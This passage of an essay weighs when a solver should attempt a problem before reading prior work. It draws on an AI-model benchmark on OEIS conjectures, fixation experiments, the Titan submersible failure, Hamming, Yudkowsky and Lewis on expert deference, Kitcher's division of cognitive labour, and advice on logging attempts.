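An AI model can attempt the same problem with and without access to prior work, which people cannot do because they remember their first attempt. Adamczewski (2026) ran this comparison in *OEIS Open*, using 100 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Three models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean on a budget of $200. In one version they had basic tools, and in another they could also search an archive of 476,000 mathematics papers.

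The archive made no measurable difference. Two of the models resolved 36% to 41% of the conjectures and the third resolved 28% or 29%, whichever version they used. With only 100 conjectures, chance can move a score by about five percentage points, so the test could have missed a small benefit or harm.

The result is weak evidence about the effect of not knowing prior work, because the models without the archive had been trained on much of the same literature. The comparison is closer to one between a mathematician with a library and the same mathematician working from memory. The archive also included papers only up to 2022, and many of the conjectures had little prior work to find. Adamczewski drew the 100 conjectures from a set of 492, and for 47% of that set, the database listed no references or links for the sequence.

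Adamczewski and Bloom still gave models the same archive in their test on Erdős problems, in case newer models used it better. To test the effect of ignorance itself, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with a field's literature and one without it, then give both the same problems.

### Which evidence applies to which problem

The fixation experiments and the wartime study gave seemingly conflicting results because they measured the loss of different things. The chess players lost one misleading idea and kept all their skill, while the scientists lost a steady supply of mostly useful ideas.

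The experimenters also knew in advance that the familiar method was the wrong one, because they had designed the problem that way. A researcher does not know this. Suppose that a known method misleads people on a share q of the problems they might meet. On those problems, not knowing the method raises the chance of success by g, and on all the others it lowers the chance by h. Not knowing the method then helps on average only if

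q × g > (1 − q) × h

which is the same as

q > h ÷ (g + h)

On Luchins's last problem, 95% of people without the practice succeeded, compared with 36% of those with it, so g, the gain from not knowing a method when it misleads, was 59 percentage points. His experiment does not give a value for h, the loss from not knowing a method when it works. If h were 30 points, ignorance would help overall only when the method misled people on more than about a third of problems. In the laboratory that share was 100%, so the experiments show how large g can be but don't measure how often a researcher will meet such a problem.

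Researchers also have more time than the chess players did. The players who failed gave up on finding a better move within seconds, and Sheridan and Reingold allowed three minutes. A researcher has years to notice that an approach isn't working, as Michael Ventris did when his grid kept producing Greek words. But Bilalić and colleagues cite research in which people went back to the same method after it had repeatedly failed, so extra time doesn't guarantee that they will abandon it. And fixation on a method that partly works could last for decades in a field where everyone learns it from everyone else.

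Fixation is therefore a serious risk when a problem is easy to state, the tools are familiar, and a standard first step has brought some progress and then stalled. Erdős problem 1196, where earlier attempts began the same way, fits this description well. A person who knows the general subject but not the earlier attempts on a particular problem is in much the same position as the chess players who saw only the altered board, so avoiding fixation need not require complete ignorance.

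Not knowing prior work does more harm when the solution needs results or techniques that take years to develop, such as the number theory behind the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It also does more harm when each wrong turn takes a lot of time or money, as in laboratory science, where a published failure can save others months of work, and when a field moves so fast that last year's best papers change what is worth trying. American biochemistry in 1914 met at least the last of these conditions.

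Many problems have features of both kinds. Outside the laboratory, there is little sign that starting from nothing is generally an advantage. For example, it did not set InnoCentive's winners apart.

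## Deciding whether to attempt a problem before reading about it

Thinking about a problem before reading how others approached it can keep a solver from fixating on their methods, but most people who start from nothing gain no advantage. Whether to try first depends on the problem. The steps below begin with the easiest checks, so a person learns early whether an attempt is worth making.

1. Find out whether anyone has already solved the problem, without reading how people tried.
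2. Estimate a success rate from comparable attempts.
3. Work out what a failure would cost, and who would pay for it.
4. Set a time limit.
5. Make the attempt.
6. Read the prior work, even after a success, which may be a rediscovery.
7. Log the result.

### Checking for a known solution

Suppose that half of all problems of a certain kind already have a solution, that a two-hour search finds it 80% of the time, and that an attempt takes ten hours. The search will find a solution in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of cases and save ten hours each time. On average it saves 4 of the 10 hours, at a cost of 2. In general, searching first is worthwhile when

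q × d × T > s

where q is the share of such problems that people have already solved, d is the chance that a search finds the solution, T is the length of the attempt and s is the length of the search. In the example, the search pays for itself if q is above 25%. Before a 2,000-hour attempt, it would pay even if only one such problem in 800 had a known solution.

Out of 100 such problems, 50 are open and the search misses the solutions to 10 others, so when a search finds nothing, there is a 10 in 60 chance (17%) that someone has already solved the problem. Another two-hour search would save at most 1.7 hours on average, so it isn't worth doing.

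The probability q that a solution has already been published is higher for problems that look easy, because others will have found them easy too. In Google DeepMind's January run on Erdős problems, for example, forgotten published solutions outnumbered new ones by nine to four.

Searching for an existing solution can also reveal how other people approached the problem. The simplest way to avoid this is to ask someone else, such as a colleague or a librarian, to say only whether a solution exists. An AI model can do the same if told not to describe any methods. Someone searching alone can read titles and statements of results and skip the rest. If there is a solution, a person who needs the answer should read it, but someone who wants practice can still attempt the problem.

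### Estimating the odds and setting a limit

An estimate of the chance of success should come from attempts by people with similar preparation, not from how promising the idea feels. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, imagines a mother who plans to start day trading because she is sure that Google's share price will fall. Her family can object without knowing anything about Google, because research suggests that most day traders make little money. She may read about big successes online, but she won't hear about everyone who went bust.

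The time limit follows from the estimated chance of success. Suppose comparable attempts suggest a 20% chance that a problem is within someone's reach, and that if it is, each five-hour session has a 50% chance of solving it. Each failed session makes it more likely that the problem is out of reach.

| Session | Chance that the problem is within reach | Chance that this session solves it |
|---|---|---|
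| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

If a solution would be worth 100 hours of the person's time, a five-hour session is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 5%. The person should therefore stop after two sessions, which together have a 15% chance of success. It is best to set this limit in advance, because after ten hours most people have a half-working idea they want to rescue.

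Someone who plans to read the literature and try again anyway should count only the chance of success that the early attempt adds. Suppose this person would solve the problem 30% of the time by reading first, and 38% of the time by trying first and reading afterwards. If a solution is worth 100 hours of work, the extra 8 percentage points are worth eight hours. The early attempt takes ten hours, so it would be worth making only if it took less time or the solution were more valuable.

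Trying a problem before reading about it makes more sense when answers are easy to check, as with a chess problem or a proof that a computer can verify. If checking takes an expert's time, the solver is shifting work onto someone else, like the people who sent proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem to Göttingen. Trying first also makes more sense when a failed attempt loses little more than the time spent on it.

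The number of earlier attempts matters too. If few people have tried, there is little prior work to miss and no long record of failure. If many have tried but all took the same approach, their failures are weak evidence about other approaches, and fifty such attempts may be little more informative than one. Whoever does the search can report only how many people have tried and whether they started the same way.

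Reading first makes the most sense when people have already failed at the problem in many different ways, because an idea that seems new has probably been tried. It is also better when mistakes show up late or would harm other people.

### When failure is expensive: the Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate built the submersible Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Deep-diving submersibles usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium, but Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium end pieces. On 18 June 2023 it imploded at a depth of 3,346 metres, killing all five people on board, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

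The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the loss of OceanGate's Titan submersible was preventable and resulted primarily from the company's failure to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance.

OceanGate knew about much of the relevant prior work. Boeing had studied the design's feasibility and warned that the glued joints were among its most critical parts, and that damage to the hull's inner layers could make it buckle. Boeing and other experts urged OceanGate to test the adhesive under realistic conditions. In 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard cracking during a test dive in an earlier Titan hull and told Rush that a flaw could spread and cause a catastrophic failure. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition, and staff then found a large crack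 in the hull. The director lost his job, and OceanGate eventually replaced the hull.

In 2022, as Titan's second hull surfaced from Dive 80, people inside it and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. Rush decided that the submersible had probably shifted in its frame. Sensors had recorded a change in how the hull responded to pressure, but OceanGate plotted the readings against time, which hid the change. After Titan imploded on Dive 88, investigators plotted the same readings against depth and saw at once that the hull had already been damaged.

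Titan's safety was hard to check, and failure was disastrous. A safe return from one dive did not show that the hull would survive the next, because damage built up with each dive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that OceanGate never confirmed that the finished cylinder had the properties its designers had assumed, so the company did not know how long the hull would last. Even if all 87 earlier dives had been equally deep and equally risky, their safe returns would have been consistent with about a 3% chance of disaster per dive (3 ÷ 87).

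An unconventional hull can be tested in a pressure tank until it fails, with nobody inside. OceanGate did test one-third scale models, but the Coast Guard found that it never properly analysed how many dives the full-size hull could withstand. The company also had no one who could enforce a stopping rule. Rush left the post of director of engineering vacant for the 2023 season, so there was no director to refuse to approve the expedition, as the director had in 2019. When a failure would harm other people, someone other than the solver should be able to stop the attempt.

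The Titan submersible shows how much harm unconventional engineering can do when it fails, but not how often such engineering fails, because Titan became famous for failing so terribly.

### Hamming's advice to think before reading

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, gave the classic advice in favour of trying first. In *You and Your Research* (1986), he told researchers to make sure they understood a problem and then "refuse to look at any answers" until they had worked out how they would tackle it themselves. He believed that people who always read what others have done come to think the way the others thought. His example was a very clever colleague who was always in the library and could supply references on anything. The colleague wrote some very good papers, but no effect is named after him, which Hamming attributed to his having "read too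 much".

Hamming had spent decades comparing scientists who did great work with equally able colleagues who did not, and he remembered the second group in some detail. But he gave no counts, and the example of one man in a library is weak evidence. A proper comparison would also include the researchers at Bell Laboratories who seldom read and also achieved nothing.

Hamming's advice is also narrower than people often assume. He was speaking to trained researchers, and he said that the right amount of library work depends on the field. He wanted them to read to learn which problems mattered and what was possible, and to put off only their reading about solutions. Earlier in the talk he compared knowledge to compound interest, because the more people know, the more they learn. He did once stop reading all the literature on error-correcting codes, but he had helped to create it and wanted to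 force himself to work on something else.

### When to trust oneself over experts

Refusing to look at other people's answers makes more sense for someone with a reason to think they can find a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of AI, discusses when that belief is plausible in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he uses an old joke about an economist who refuses to believe in a $20 bill on the pavement because someone would have picked it up already. The economist should check if the street is quiet, but a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of a busy railway station is probably fake or glued down.

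On this view, the decision depends on who could have corrected an error and whether they would have gained by doing so. Yudkowsky doesn't expect to beat the stock market, because thousands of skilled people make money by finding its mistakes. He trusted critics of Japan's central bank, because only one committee could change its policy and the members earned no bonus for getting it right. The bank later created far more money, and the economy grew by 2.3%. Yudkowsky counts this in his favour, though it is one episode, the growth had many possible causes, and the critics he sided with were themselves economists.

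Researchers are less likely to have missed an easy solution to a problem if many capable people have wanted the answer and would have become well known for finding it. They are more likely to have missed one if the problem falls between two fields, or if people have stayed away for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. For example, newcomers stayed out of some subfields until a star scientist died.

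In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, Yudkowsky estimates how often a person should expect to succeed.

| What the person does | How often |
|---|---|
| Substantially improves on what civilisation knows, after years of work | 0 to 2 times in a lifetime |
| Combines the ideas of dissenting experts into something better for their own use, after weeks of research | About once a year |
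| Picks a side in an existing dispute between experts | Many times |

He compares the last of these to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it. He also warns that people who look for incompetence will find it everywhere, so an explanation of why the experts failed is worth little if it applies equally well to any field.

Yudkowsky describes two experiments of his own. He put up 130 light bulbs to treat his partner's winter depression, and they worked. He also spent weeks researching and months adjusting a meal-replacement drink for weight loss, which did not work in the long run. Both relied on prior work, since he says none of his beliefs about human metabolism were original. A reader of the book objected in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* that "we still have no idea what fraction of good-looking ideas are actually good".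 The denominator is missing here too, and one success and one failure aren't enough to estimate the fraction.

Lewis, by contrast, argues that people should nearly always adopt the balance of expert opinion and give their own view no more weight than that of any other equally qualified person. If Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees, is 40% sure, an outsider who knew only this would say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say the same, since neither has a reason to think the other is the one making the mistake. If one of them knows far more, the other should defer.

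According to Lewis, people who dismiss experts as biased also have to explain why their own judgment is better, because an amateur may have the same biases and less knowledge. He adds that even admired contrarians, like venture capitalists, are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more than half the time.

Yudkowsky and Lewis disagree mainly about whether anyone can tell in advance which expert opinions are weak. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn to do this by making predictions and checking them. He recommends betting money, and admits losing $25 by betting against the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Lewis has looked for people who can tell which expert opinions to challenge and has not found any. Neither has tallied such judgements, so the question remains open.

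Lewis separates what a person believes from what they work on. A researcher can think her idea is right from the arguments alone, conclude that it is probably wrong after considering other people's views, and still decide to pursue it.

Lewis also has a reason for people to form their own view before hearing other people's. If Charlie adjusts his opinion towards Adam's and then reports it as his own, anyone who averages the group's opinions counts Adam's more than once. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight, in which people speak in turn:

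guess = D × the crowd's average so far + (1 − D) × the person's own observation

The more people defer (the higher D is), the more slowly the average approaches the true weight. If D is 90%, the first person's guess still makes up about 66% of the average after 100 guesses, compared with 1% if nobody defers. A field could hold on to a poor first idea in the same way if everyone in it studied the standard approach before thinking about the problem themselves.

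### Why independent attempts repeat each other

When newcomers attempt a problem before reading about it, the benefit to their field depends on their ideas being different from one another. John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argues in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022) that newcomers to his field usually have similar ideas.

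Some people had suggested funding nearly everyone who wanted to try. Like venture capitalists, they reasoned that a few researchers produce most of the value and funders can't identify them beforehand, so funders should place many unrelated bets. Wentworth replies that the bets are related. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training one AI to help control another. More theoretical newcomers tend to reinvent a known method for working out what people want from how they behave, and Wentworth's own first idea was a version of it.

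Suppose a funder supports 100 newcomers, each with an idea that has a 1% chance of working. If all the ideas are different, there is a 63% chance that at least one works. If 75 of the newcomers have the same idea, the funder has backed only 26 ideas, and the chance falls to 23%.

Wentworth says his figures are impressions, but his explanation is plausible for other fields. People with a similar education who read the same problem statement will often take the same first step. If they skip the literature, they avoid the field's habits but keep the ones they share with other educated people. Nearly all the solutions sent to Göttingen used little more than school mathematics, so many probably repeated each other too.

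Several commenters on Wentworth's post defended the newcomers. One wrote that insiders' ideas are also too alike, because insiders share tools, analogies and background knowledge as well as theories, and suggested pairing outsiders with experts. evhub thought the common first ideas were whole research topics, too broad to count as solutions, but not bad. Radford Neal pointed out that a veteran's reason for rejecting an idea may be wrong, and that a newcomer will notice this more easily when reading a paper than when talking to a mentor. This is a good reason to read sceptically after an attempt and to check whether the usual objection applies.

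Wentworth answered that he gives his students little feedback and prefers that they look for flaws in their own plans, ideally with others at the same stage. He thinks most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to something useful, and that this practice shortens that time. Someone working alone can do something similar by writing down their first idea, assuming many others have had it, and looking for another before the time limit runs out.

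### Gambles that help a community

An attempt that is not worthwhile for the person making it can still be good for a field. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If every scientist chooses the method most likely to succeed, they may all choose the same one, even though the field would do better if some tried something else.

In a simplified example, ten research groups are working on a problem. There is a 60% chance that the standard method can solve it at all, and a 10% chance that an unusual method can. If a method can work, each group that uses it has a 50% chance of finding the solution. A group therefore has a 30% chance of success with the standard method and a 5% chance with the unusual one.

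If nine groups are already using the standard method, there is a 59.9% chance that at least one of them will succeed. A tenth group using the same method would raise this chance by less than 0.1 percentage points, because when it succeeded, another group usually would too. A tenth group using the unusual method would raise it by 2 points. The chance of a solution is highest, at 63.1%, when seven groups use the standard method and three use the unusual one.

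Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can push scientists towards such a split. Ambitious scientists avoid a crowded method because each of them has little chance of being first. Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defended the custom of giving all the credit to the first discoverer on similar grounds. Society gains little when someone makes the same discovery again, so rewarding only the first encourages scientists to work where they add the most.

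In the example, credit is too weak an incentive for a group to switch to the unusual method. If successful groups are equally likely to finish first, switching cuts a group's chance of winning the credit from 6% to under 3%. Switching improves that chance only when more than 27 groups are competing. With 27 or fewer, someone has to pay a group to switch.

This is a job for funders, who can gain from a set of risky projects even if most fail. They should fund different approaches, not just more people. They could ask applicants to describe their approach in a few lines, group the similar ones, and fund a few from each group. They might also support some people who have read the literature and some who have not, since each group is likely to miss different things. Because each researcher will probably fail, the funding should cover their time and leave them able to return to ordinary work,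 particularly as changing fields tends to lower the impact of a researcher's papers.

The community argument does not justify putting people at risk without their informed consent, as OceanGate did when it hid the crack in its first hull from its customers. A failed attempt also helps the community only if other people learn that it failed, because otherwise they may try the same thing.

### Logging attempts

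For a registered report, researchers submit their plan for a study before they know the result, and the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

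If 44% is the true success rate, correcting for missing failures implies that a supported hypothesis was about 30 times as likely as an unsupported one to appear in an ordinary paper. That is ten times the ratio among the social scientists in the TESS archive, so unpublished studies probably don't explain the whole gap. An approved plan, like the registration of heart trials, also makes it harder to turn a failure into a success after seeing the data. The gap is large enough to matter even though the kinds of study differed as well, since many registered reports repeated earlier experiments and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

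A person working alone can get some of the same protection from a log. The entry below is invented.

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem | Keep greenhouse vents free of frost without electricity. Solved if a vent stays clear for seven nights below −5 °C. |
| Start date | 3 February |
| What was read | A textbook chapter on heat. Nothing on frost prevention. A friend searched for two hours and reported only that no solution turned up. |
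| Stopping rule | Two weekends or £200, whichever comes first |
| Outcome | Failed on 15 February. The vent froze on the second night. Later reading showed that two growers had tried the same idea. |

The solver should fill in every line except the outcome before starting, and add the outcome when the limit runs out, even if it is only "gave up". Writing the entry at the start puts abandoned attempts on record and stops the solver from changing the definition of success later. Sharing the entry with someone or posting it publicly at that point also makes it harder to delete a failure unnoticed.

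After twenty log entries, a person can compare their success rate with what they had expected. If many people pooled their logs, researchers could use the line about reading to compare those who tried first with those who read first on similar problems, with the failures included.
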